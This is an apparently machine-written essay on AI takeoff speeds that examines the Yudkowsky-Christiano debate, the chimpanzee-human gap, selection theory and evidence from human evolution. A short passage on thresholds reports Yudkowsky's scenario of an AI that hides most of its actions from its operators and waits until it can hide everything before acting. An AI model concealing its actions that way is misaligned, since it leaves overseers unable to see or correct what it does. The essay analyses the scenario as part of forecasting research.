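# Optimisation pressure and the continuity of progress: why an optimised metric may improve smoothly while other capabilities jump

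## The argument from chimpanzees and humans, and Christiano's reply

Chimpanzees and humans descend from a common ancestor that lived a few million years ago. They share about 95% of their genetic material, and their brains have much the same anatomy, although a human brain is around four times as large. Yet humans have developed writing, built nuclear weapons and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. This gap opened very fast by the standards of evolution.

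Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) worry that if a modest change in the design of a brain once produced an enormous change in ability, a modest change in the design of an AI system might do the same. Takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming, could then be very short. The best-known proponent of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The best-known reply came in February 2018 from Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas people build AI to be useful, so its usefulness should grow steadily.

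### Yudkowsky's argument for a leap

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson doubted it. Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains*, from 23 November, imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans without ever seeing an intelligence. One, Skeptic, reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the new hominids, so if hominids turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95% as good. Readers know this is false, but explaining why is harder. The other observer, Believer, can only guess that the cause might be compound interest on learning during childhood, or a critical threshold at which a single missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying.

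A reader commenting under the post offered a more mundane explanation. Genes rarely cross between species, so innovations in the human line could not spread to chimpanzees. Among humans, innovations spread through imitation and talk, which limits how far ahead the first group to have them can get. The comment is relevant to how large a lead one AI developer could gain over others, which is a separate question from how fast AI as a whole improves.

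A day later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky called human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains and attributed this to a cascade. He guessed that better modelling of other individuals led to better self-modelling, which helped to make language possible; language gave rise to politics, and politics raised the rewards for outwitting rivals. On this account, steady selection pressure could produce an apparent break without speeding up, because one improvement led to another, and that one to a third. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a sample of one, from an optimisation process very different from human thought.

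Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gave the fullest version of the argument, recasting it as a question about returns, or how much cognitive ability a given amount of optimisation produces. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the one before, human evolution should have slowed drastically. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, while the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million.

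Yudkowsky's second clue was that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking with only 19%. If extra thinking were of little use to the animal, selection would favour the lower energy use and the brain would shrink. Human brains grew instead, so the extra thinking, and the extra neurons, must have been worth the energy they used. He nevertheless concluded that most of the difference between apes and humans lies in better algorithms rather than brain size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster.

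Yudkowsky extended the argument to AI by pointing to the inefficiency of natural selection. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If such an inefficient process kept finding large improvements, he argued, engineers with foresight should find the same progress no harder. An AI that could redesign itself would do better still, because it could use each gain to find the next. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson describes where this leads. An AI with a powerful new insight into the architecture of minds uses its advantage to find another such insight, and within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

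Yudkowsky considered several objections himself. One is that humans gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, when language allowed knowledge to accumulate from one brain to the next. He accepted that there had been such thresholds but doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way over them. He also allowed that selection on brains had almost certainly become stronger in the human line. Christiano later built his reply on a similar point. Yudkowsky drew a smaller conclusion, that more selection had gone into the human brain than the elapsed time suggests, so returns to selection that seemed to accelerate might have been constant.

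### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because nothing had optimised them to be useful. On this view evolution did not strive for a useful animal and fail until it reached humans. The argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection barely selected chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The overlap between these abilities and a chimpanzee's ordinary tasks is not zero, or humans would never have evolved, but it is small enough that simple changes to a chimpanzee might improve the abilities a great deal.
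2. The traits that raise fitness can change quickly as a species and its environment change. An ability that made almost no difference to survival can come under strong selection. Christiano expects nothing analogous in AI projects.
3. Natural selection cannot look ahead to the skills that will matter to distant descendants, and it acts on individuals. A group that accumulates knowledge gains enormously, while the individual who passes knowledge on gains very little.
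4. Optimisation moves the quantity being optimised continuously. Other quantities can change extremely fast.
5. People who build AI will optimise it for usefulness.

Christiano concluded from these premises that progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear". He wrote that something like the shift in the second premise often does happen within stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a neural network in many small steps, but denied that it happens to the machine-learning community as a whole.

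The fourth premise involves two kinds of quantity. An optimised metric is the quantity by which a process selects among variants or designs, such as reproductive fitness in evolution or training loss, a measure of a neural network's errors, in training. A by-product capability is an ability that changes as a side effect of optimising something else. Christiano argues that fitness was the optimised metric throughout, and that the capacity for science was a by-product capability that happened to increase sharply.

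The biology alone can't support the forecast about AI, so Christiano gave further arguments. One worry was that AI might lack some general-purpose ability, which he called universality, and improve suddenly on acquiring it. He replied that if the ability is so valuable, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so it will first arrive in a weak form. He also argued that anyone able to raise a given sum to train a world-conquering AI should expect that someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a system that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits in the meantime. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano added that technologies on which people have spent little are easier to improve sharply, and that he expected enormous spending on everything relevant to AI. His prediction of smooth progress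 therefore assumes a crowded and well-funded field, and a neglected area of AI could still improve suddenly without contradicting it.

Christiano also put the argument in Bayesian terms. The prior probability of his story limits how much we can learn from the chimpanzee case about the nature of intelligence. Suppose that the story, if true, makes a large gap between chimpanzees and humans almost certain. Then even someone who thinks that intelligence is not prone to leaps should have given such a gap at least the probability of the story. If that probability is one half, observing the gap can at most double the odds that intelligence is prone to leaps, which would move a person from 20% to 33%. If the story had only a 10% chance of being right, the odds could rise tenfold and the same person could end at 71%. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that theories which explain away the few awkward data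 points often do not deserve high priors. He also held that evolution's success in finding humans reveals something about the possible designs of minds, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that evolution is a poor designer, but they draw different conclusions from this. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should be able to make progress at least as easily as evolution did, and should therefore expect gains as large. Christiano infers that evolution left large gains unexploited for a long time, and that engineers who want those gains will make them sooner and in smaller steps. Both could be right about the total gain while disagreeing about the size of the steps. The size of the steps depends on whether the gains can be made in pieces at all, and whether people recognise a valuable piece when it is within reach.

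In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo called Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and said it depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave very rough confidence levels of 50% for the first claim and 30% for the second. He found the argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

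### Three claims that need separate evidence

Readers of Christiano's reply can easily confuse three claims that differ greatly in strength: that the evolutionary case is weak evidence for a leap in AI, that optimised metrics tend to move smoothly, and that AI's usefulness will grow smoothly.

The evolutionary case could be weak evidence for a leap in AI even if optimised metrics often jump. Suppose the gap between chimpanzees and humans came mostly from the one-off threshold that Yudkowsky discussed, at which knowledge began to accumulate from brain to brain. AI systems learn from a civilisation that crossed that threshold long ago, so the gap would be little guide to how they will progress. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the evidence from evolution, but he targets a different version of the analogy, in which evolution, a slow outer process,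 built a much faster learner, the human mind, and AI training will supposedly do the same. Someone who accepts Pope's conclusion or Christiano's could still think a leap likely for other reasons.

Smooth progress on an optimised metric also does not guarantee smooth progress in usefulness. The inference works only if developers optimise usefulness itself, which is hard to measure. In practice they need a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). If they optimise the proxy, usefulness becomes a by-product, as the ability to do science was in the evolution of apes. Ngo thought it possible that people will build very capable AI this way, by optimising for whichever tasks are easiest to measure and seem to need intelligence, and hoping that the skills carry over. In that case, usefulness could leap even though the optimised metric improved smoothly.

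AI's usefulness could also improve smoothly for reasons unrelated to Christiano's premises. Ngo mentions in a footnote that people can fill in the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system that does part of a job well is useful long before it can do the whole job. An animal in the wild has no such help and must be competent all round to survive. If human help is the main reason usefulness improves smoothly, progress should become less smooth as AI systems take over whole jobs without people to cover for them.

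### What counts as a jump

The dispute is hard to settle while "sudden" stays vague. A jump is a sudden rise well above the past trend, and we can measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for ten years, from 40 to 60. The trend predicts 62 for the next year. If a new system scores 82 instead, it is 20 points above the trend, a jump of ten years' progress.

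A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a sudden rise in level. If the score in the same example begins to rise by 6 points a year, it reaches 66 after one year, which is two years ahead of the old trend and could be mistaken for noise. After five years it reaches 90, where the old trend predicted 70. The lead is again ten years, but no single year contained a jump. Someone who saw only the first and last scores of those five years could not tell the two cases apart. This difficulty arises in practice because the fossil record and the early history of many technologies provide few data points.

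The answer also depends on the scale. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, starting at 1 and doubling every year to reach 512 after nine years. On a linear scale, it has risen by an average of about 57 a year, so the rise from 512 to 1,024 in the tenth year looks like nine years of progress at once. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the series is a straight line and the tenth year adds exactly one year of progress.

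Christiano's word "linear" is best read as meaning that progress will stay close to what one would extrapolate from the recent past on a scale chosen in advance, often a logarithmic one. He cannot have meant that AI's usefulness, measured in dollars, for example, will rise by the same amount every year, because the same essay describes continuously accelerating growth as compatible with his view. The scale has to be chosen in advance because one can make almost any rising curve straight by choosing a suitable axis afterwards, so a prediction that allowed this would rule out almost no pattern of growth.

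### Slow and fast takeoff

Definitions of "slow" also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts summarises, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

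The slow version is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A takeoff that barely passed Christiano's test would count as moderate in Bostrom's terms. AI Impacts found only two periods in history when world output probably doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and both were before 3000 BC.

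*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a worked example to show how little warning the slow case might give. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing about 1% of what humans produced. With human output held fixed, the total grows by about 2% in the first of those years, then by 7%, 20% and 50%, and then by 100% in the doubling year. Over the four years before the doubling year, the total falls just short of doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this takeoff counts as slow under the test. If AI output quadrupled each year, the economy would fail the test. In both cases AI output follows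 a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no jumps. Christiano described the same effect in 2021: when AI output overtakes human output, the slope of the total changes rather rapidly because the faster-growing part now dominates the sum.

World output is an imperfect proxy for AI's usefulness. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near 5% a year until a sufficiently powerful AI went around them. His scenario would fail Christiano's test even if AI systems' abilities had improved smoothly, because the obstacles to their use would suddenly stop holding back growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

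## What optimisation implies about smoothness in theory

Christiano's fourth premise claims that a by-product capability can change extremely fast and that an optimised metric moves continuously. A standard equation in evolutionary biology makes the claim about by-products precise and largely supports it. No comparable theorem shows that optimised metrics move continuously. They do under some conditions, but AI development may not meet them.

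### Selection on correlated traits

Livestock breeders use a simple rule to predict the results of their choices. If the parents they choose exceed the herd's average by an amount *S*, the offspring will exceed it by *h*²*S*, where *h*² is the heritability, roughly the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, explains how the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold adapted this rule to nature, where fitness varies by degrees and nobody sets a cut-off. For several traits at once, the result is Lande's equation:

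Δz̄ = Gβ

- Δz̄ lists how far the population's average for each trait moves in one generation.
- β, the selection gradient, lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait while the other traits stay fixed. Relative fitness is an individual's reproductive success divided by the population's average.
- G, the genetic covariance matrix, is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the heritable variance of each trait. The other entries are covariances, which are large when genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another.

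Each trait can therefore change in two ways, which *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* distinguishes as a direct and an indirect response. The direct response is the trait's own variance times the selection on it. The indirect response is the sum, over all the other traits, of the trait's covariance with the other trait times the selection on that other trait. A by-product capability changes only through the indirect response.

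Suppose a population has two traits, foraging and teaching, each with a heritable variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.05. At first only foraging affects fitness, with a selection gradient (β) of 1, so foraging improves by 1 unit a generation and teaching by 0.05. If teaching then begins to affect fitness just as strongly, each trait improves by 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 units a generation. Foraging now improves 5% faster than before, and teaching improves 21 times as fast. A biologist who measured only foraging would barely notice the change, though it might look remarkable to one who measured only teaching.

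This is a change of slope, not a jump. Teaching rises by 5 units in the last 100 generations before the change and by 105 in the 100 generations after it, but never by more than 1.05 in a single generation. Measured against past progress, as in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, teaching moves 20 generations ahead of its old trend in the first generation after the change, and another 20 ahead in each later generation. With a jump, teaching would move ahead once and then return to its old rate of growth.

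The speed-up depends on the covariance. With equal selection and variances of 1, it is (1 + *c*)/*c* for a covariance *c*, so a covariance of 0.5 gives only a 3-fold speed-up and one of 0.9 about 2.1-fold. Christiano's story therefore works only if the ability to do science was loosely tied to whatever selection was improving in the ancestors of humans, as he assumes in his first premise. If the covariance were slightly negative, teaching would have declined until selection began to act on it.

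Lande's equation describes the response to selection only under "certain simplifying conditions" (Watanabe, 2023, *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*). The example above also keeps G constant while β changes. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans happened to be general enough to design nuclear plants. In the equation's terms, his account is closer to the reverse of the example, with the covariances in G growing while β stays constant. If the covariance in the example rose from 0.05 to 0.9 while selection still acted only on foraging, and just as strongly, teaching would improve 18 times as fast. The equation can describe either history, so it can't be used to determine which one occurred.

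The equation's form carries over to AI. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods share one structure. Each combines a force that pushes towards better performance, such as β, with a table that rescales the push, such as G. Some methods also add momentum or random noise. Two abilities of a neural network can also be correlated because they depend on the same adjustable numbers, so training on one can improve the other. But Frank presents the shared structure as mathematics, not as an empirical hypothesis, and it does not guarantee that a network's abilities will improve gradually.

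### Fisher's theorem and rising fitness

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem does not prove that a population's average fitness always rises, although many readers thought it did because a variance cannot be negative. If it did prove this, it would be a natural foundation for Christiano's fourth premise.

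Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the total change in average fitness as

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here p lists the gene frequencies, p′ the frequencies a generation later, and b each gene's average effect on fitness. Fisher's theorem covers only b·Δp, the part of the change that comes from shifting gene frequencies while the genes' effects stay fixed. This part equals the heritable variance in fitness (with average fitness scaled to 1), so it is never negative. The remainder, p′·Δb, comes from changes in the genes' effects, caused by changes in the environment or in other genes. It can be negative, and it can be larger than the part Fisher described. In 1941 Fisher insisted that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

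*The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which selfish individuals outdo their neighbours while making everyone worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that an individual's fitness is 1, plus 0.1 if it is selfish, minus 0.3 times the selfish fraction of the population. Selfish individuals are always fitter than the rest, so they spread until everyone is selfish, and average fitness falls from 1 to 0.8. Fisher expected a less drastic outcome. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him supposing that a deteriorating environment, including the evolution of other species, would hold the general level of adaptation nearly constant.

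In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) tested the theorem on three wild populations of partridge pea, an annual plant, in Minnesota and Iowa. They planted seeds from the same families in three successive years and counted how many new seeds each planted seed produced. At one site the average was 2.0 in 2015, 0.9 in 2016 and 4.4 in 2017, while selection within each year raised it by between 0.1 and 0.5. Across the three populations, selection almost always raised fitness significantly, but by considerably less than the theorem predicted. Environmental differences between years usually changed fitness more than selection did, so a graph of average fitness over time would be jagged even though selection acted throughout.

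The part of the change that the theorem covers can also come in bursts, because the variance in fitness is not constant. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by half. When one individual in 1,000 carries it, average fitness rises by about 0.00025 a generation. About 17 generations later, half the population carries it and average fitness rises by 0.05 a generation, 200 times as fast. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a modified version of Fisher's result and concludes only that variance in fitness causes change, not necessarily progress.

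### Why people might make a metric smooth

Christiano's case for smooth progress therefore has to rest on how people develop technology, not on a general law of optimisation. One mechanism is that designers give up other qualities to get more of a valuable ability. The best combinations of ability, speed, cost and so on that anyone knows how to build at a given time form a frontier. A reader summarised Christiano's position as the claim that this frontier moves gradually, and Christiano called the summary accurate.

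Suppose a general reasoning ability first becomes possible in a system that costs $1,000 a day to run, and the cost then halves every year. In the first year, only people who value the ability at more than $1,000 a day will pay for it. Someone who values it at $10 a day will wait nearly seven years. If users' valuations are well spread between these figures, the total benefit rises throughout that period. An animal species has no equivalent of these early customers, because a brain that uses more energy than its reproductive benefit justifies will disappear, even if it would have been valuable to the species' distant descendants.

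The mechanism only works if the ability has a weak or expensive version that designers recognise as worth having. Even then, a new idea could move the frontier itself a long way at once. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that general ability would very plausibly arrive earlier in AI than it did in evolution, in systems weaker than the first humans. But he denied that years would have to pass before anything dramatic happened, since a developer could quickly give an exciting prototype 100 times the computing power. Trading cost for ability makes an early version likely but doesn't determine how long that version will stay the best available.

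Developers fixing the most common failures first could also explain steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose we rank a system's types of failure by frequency, each type is 10% rarer than the one before it, and every new release fixes the seven most common types that remain. Each release then has 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its predecessor's failure rate. If the length of the tasks a system can complete is inversely proportional to its failure rate, that length roughly doubles with each release, and progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If developers learned to fix 14 types per release, the line would become steeper, with task length growing more than fourfold each time.

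Progress in this model is smooth because of its assumptions about failures. If one discovery removed 35 types of failure at once, task length would grow 40-fold in a single release, as much as it would normally grow in five. Whether that can happen depends on whether failures have separate causes or a common one, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. The model also covers only failures that somebody is trying to fix. An ability that no developer monitors would improve by luck or as a by-product.

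A third source of smoothness is averaging over many parts. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. At every step, the model picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and the components that depend on it, and keeps the new costs if their sum is lower. The optimised metric is the cost of the whole technology. On average, it falls as a power of the number of attempts, so each doubling of attempts cuts it by the same percentage, about 20% for a typical combination of difficulty and complexity.

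Individual runs of the model could stray far from that average. In one design, four equally slow components came to dominate the total cost, which fell steadily. In another, a single component improved much more slowly than the rest, and the total cost fell in large drops separated by long pauses. Both designs were optimised for cost, but only the first improved smoothly, because the effect of improving a component depends on its share of the total. If a technology has 100 equally costly components, halving the cost of one cuts the total by 0.5%. If one component accounts for 80% of the total, halving its cost cuts the total by 40%.

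Real engineers don't choose components at random. If they work on the worst bottleneck first, as in the model of common failures, the pauses should be shorter than in these simulations. But the drops could be just as large if only a single good idea can fix the bottleneck.

### Steep ground and long waits

Optimising a metric directly might even make it improve less smoothly. Natural selection and gradient descent are both hill-climbing methods, which make small changes and keep to directions that improve the metric, so they head straight for any steep rise nearby. In a space with a million adjustable numbers, a step in a random direction typically changes the metric about a thousandth as much as an equal step straight uphill. Direct optimisation will therefore probably find a rapid jump in the metric that a process aiming at something else would probably miss.

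This objection refutes the claim that direct optimisation automatically produces smoothness, but it does less damage to Christiano's forecast. A direct optimiser finds the nearby jumps early, while the ability is still weak and unimportant, and then has fewer left to find. On this reasoning, gains should be sudden when people first pursue a goal seriously and steadier once they have pursued it for a long time. That fits Christiano's expectation that neglected technologies are easier to improve sharply.

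The reasoning fails when a steep part of the fitness landscape lies beyond a flat one, because a hill-climber on the flat part has no slope to follow. Suppose fitness rises only when a block of ten binary digits consists entirely of ones. The other 1,023 possible blocks are equally fit, so selection does not favour a block with nine ones over a block with none. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* describes simulations with rewards of this general kind, in which a population's average fitness stayed level for long periods, rose suddenly, then levelled off again. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* found the same pattern where populations had to pass through less fit forms to reach fitter ones. In both cases, average fitness rose only after a rare mutant reached a fitter form and its descendants took over.

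These simulations are a counterexample to the claim that an optimised metric moves continuously. The rule that assigned fitness never changed, so a shift in selection cannot explain the sudden rises. But the researchers chose a rule that gives no credit for partial success. If a block with nine ones were fitter than a block with eight, the population could climb one digit at a time. Partial success is often useful, since people will pay for a translation program that makes some mistakes, but some systems are worthless until every part works. Experiments with bacteria and digital organisms can show how often evolving populations face each situation, but not which one AI developers face.

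Foresight lets engineers work towards a design that brings no benefit yet, where natural selection would get stuck, but engineers can also overlook something for years. In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another researcher in AI safety, argued that even optimisers as poor as evolution should make continuous progress if they keep judging AI systems by their usefulness. He thought deeper understanding was more likely than incompetence to cause discontinuities, and gave nuclear weapons as an example. Ngo answered that people who are clever enough to find simple and powerful changes may still look in the wrong direction for long periods. Meanwhile they build up an overhang, a stock of unused resources such as computing power that they can exploit at once when they find a new idea.

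### Feedback and thresholds

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In their exchange, Yudkowsky objected that feedback is not so gradual, citing nuclear chain reactions. A reaction's multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 0.00005 times its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows to about 22,000 times. If both start at the same size, the 0.2% difference in the factor leaves one nearly 500 million times larger than the other. If improvements to AI lead to further improvements, a gradual gain in AI's skill at research could carry the process over a similar threshold between dying out and growing.

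The example depends heavily on the number of rounds. After only 50 rounds, the two reactions are 0.95 and 1.05 times their starting size. Ten thousand rounds of fission can happen very quickly, but if a round of AI research takes a week, 10,000 rounds take 192 years. At that pace, a process with a factor of 1.001 needs about 13 years to double. Growth at a constant factor is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so crossing the threshold would by itself only change the slope. The process would need very short rounds, or a factor that soon climbed well above 1, to look like a jump to the people living through it.

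A process below the threshold also gives some warning if human researchers keep adding improvements. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further ones made by AI. The total from one human improvement is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. As *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the total rises from 2 to 10 to 100. Mediocre self-improvement would thus have visible effects before the process could sustain itself. How long the warning lasts depends on how fast *k* rises, which the formula doesn't determine. Yudkowsky suggested that the mediocre version might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

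He also described thresholds that involve no feedback. An AI system that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. A steady rise in its ability to hide its actions would then cause a sudden change in its behaviour. The optimised metric could therefore improve smoothly while the consequences people care about changed abruptly.

### How far the human case should change a forecast

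Since theory leaves room for both smooth progress and jumps, the evidence from human evolution could still matter a good deal. Christiano's Bayesian argument sets an upper limit on how much. Call intelligence "lumpy" if it is prone to leaps even when people are trying to improve it. Let E be the large gap between chimpanzees and humans, L the hypothesis that intelligence is lumpy, and C Christiano's story about changing selection. Assume that C has a prior probability of 0.3, that it is independent of L, and that if true it makes E certain. Then:

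P(E | L) ≤ 1

P(E | not L) ≥ P(C | not L) × P(E | C, not L) = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on L by P(E | L) / P(E | not L), which here is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end at about 45% at most (odds of 0.83 to 1).

This is a ceiling, and the actual change could be much smaller. Suppose lumpy intelligence had only a 60% chance of producing such a gap, and there is a 10% chance of the gap for some other reason if both L and C are false. The odds then rise about 1.6-fold, and the person ends at 29%. But the ceiling rises if Christiano's story makes the gap less than certain. If the story gives the gap a 50% chance, the odds could rise 6.7-fold and the person could reach 63%.

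The assumption of independence is questionable. In Christiano's account, simple changes to a chimpanzee might greatly improve its abilities, which already sounds like lumpiness. Yudkowsky argued that since evolution reached humans by adding a modest number of genes, some small changes to the design of a mind must yield large gains in ability. Ngo also found it hard to separate whether evolution took a strange path from whether the landscape is rough.

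Shah thought the two questions could be kept apart. He imagined studying physics for years and then turning to abstract algebra. He would learn it much faster than most beginners, and a graph of his ability in algebra would show a sharp rise. The rise would reveal little about algebra, because he had been learning something else until then. Shah and Ngo did disagree about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought this progress would be much more continuous than it was in human evolution, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would not.

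Much of this disagreement comes from using "lumpiness" in two senses. Christiano's story implies that a small change can bring a large gain in an ability that selection has long neglected, but not that such gains remain after many people have searched for them. The second sense is the one that matters for AI and the one L has here. In that sense, independence is a reasonable but rough approximation.

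The ceiling can also be found without assuming independence. If L has a prior of 20% and C a prior of 30%, the probability of C when L is false is at least 12.5%, and it is that low only if L makes C certain. The odds on L can then rise at most 8-fold, which would raise a person's probability for L from 20% to 67%. So a strong link between the two hypotheses would weaken Christiano's limit without removing it.

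Yudkowsky's more serious complaint was that stories which excuse awkward data often don't deserve high priors, and this applies to the figure of 0.3. If the prior were 0.05 instead, and independence were restored, the odds could rise 20-fold, taking the person from 20% to 83%. Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano had not said what the returns to improving brains would look like once people were doing the optimising, whereas Yudkowsky had tried to infer a curve from the history of hominids.

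The complaint has some force, because anyone who devises an explanation after seeing the data is likely to overestimate how plausible it would have seemed beforehand. It would be weaker if there were evidence from the human record, apart from the size of the gap itself, that selection on culture and technology strengthened at about the time those abilities began to improve rapidly.

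## What human evolution shows

Christiano's explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans requires that natural selection did not favour technology and culture for a long time, and then began to. The evidence only partly fits this, because hominins (members of the human line since its split from chimpanzees) probably benefited from using tools millions of years before their tools became complex.

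### Early selection for using tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, and are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) extrapolates from the dates of known sites and estimates that hominins began to flake stone about 3.9 million years ago. The hominin and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago, so hominins have probably made stone tools for more than half of their separate history.

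Toolmaking may well have affected who survived. Key reviews experiments in which living people with longer fingers and a stronger grip used stone flakes more efficiently. Inherited differences in the hand could therefore have affected how well an ancestor ate. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago, probably of *Homo erectus*, has a projection that braces the joint between the wrist and the middle finger against heavy loads. Teeth and guts also became smaller around the time this species appeared, which fits a diet of food sliced or pounded before eating. Key describes a loop in which better tools made a better hand or brain more useful, which in turn made further tools possible. The biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that such co-evolution may have dominated the past 2 million years of human evolution, and Key considers that period far too short.

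Much of this is inference, and Key describes some of the proposed loops as "logical conjecture". The hand bone may have made heavier tools possible, or heavier tools may have favoured the bone. There is also too little Stone Age DNA to date the genetic changes.

Even so, the evidence counts against a simple version of Christiano's story, in which evolution began to favour technology shortly before humans took over the world. It counts less against the version he wrote, because his first premise is about chimpanzees, and because using a tool is a different ability from improving one and passing the improvement on. Selection could have favoured a strong grip for 2 million years while only weakly favouring teaching, since, as he pointed out, a person who passes knowledge on gains very little from it.

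The loop also blurs the difference between Christiano's explanation and Yudkowsky's. Suppose a good learner gains 0.1% in fitness for every useful technique the group knows. As the group goes from five techniques to 50, the advantage of learning well rises from 0.5% to 5%, and selection on learning becomes ten times as strong. Selection has changed, as Christiano says, but because earlier selection succeeded, as in Yudkowsky's cascade. Something similar could happen in AI even if developers want useful systems from the start, because the value of training a skill can depend on which other skills a system already has.

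### What chimpanzees can and cannot learn

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a chimpanzee's about 28 billion and an African elephant's about 250 billion, so the number of neurons can't by itself explain why only humans have built rockets. Key reports that braincase volume increased within hominin species as well as from one species to the next, and at different rates in different species, so hominin brains don't seem to have grown in one burst.

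The difference in mental skills may also be narrower than the difference in achievements. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, including space, quantities and causes. Others concerned learning from others, communicating with them and understanding their intentions. The children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% on the physical tests, but the children did much better than either species of ape on the social ones. The researchers concluded that humans owe their unusual abilities mainly to social skills for taking part in a culture and exchanging knowledge.

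This result fits Christiano's argument, because it suggests that evolution greatly improved one neglected group of skills and left many others much as they were. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, whereas the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Equal scores at those ages could conceal an inherited human advantage that appears later. The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. Either apes have little advantage over monkeys in these skills, or the tests fail to detect a larger one.

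Some researchers hold that chimpanzees cannot copy techniques, and that each one reinvents the skills of its group, helped only by seeing where others feed and which objects they use. If so, chimpanzees could never accumulate skills that are too hard for one individual to invent. In one study, wild chimpanzees had nuts and stones available for more than a year but never learned to crack the nuts, which suggests that neighbouring groups learn the skill from each other. Critics answered that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts.

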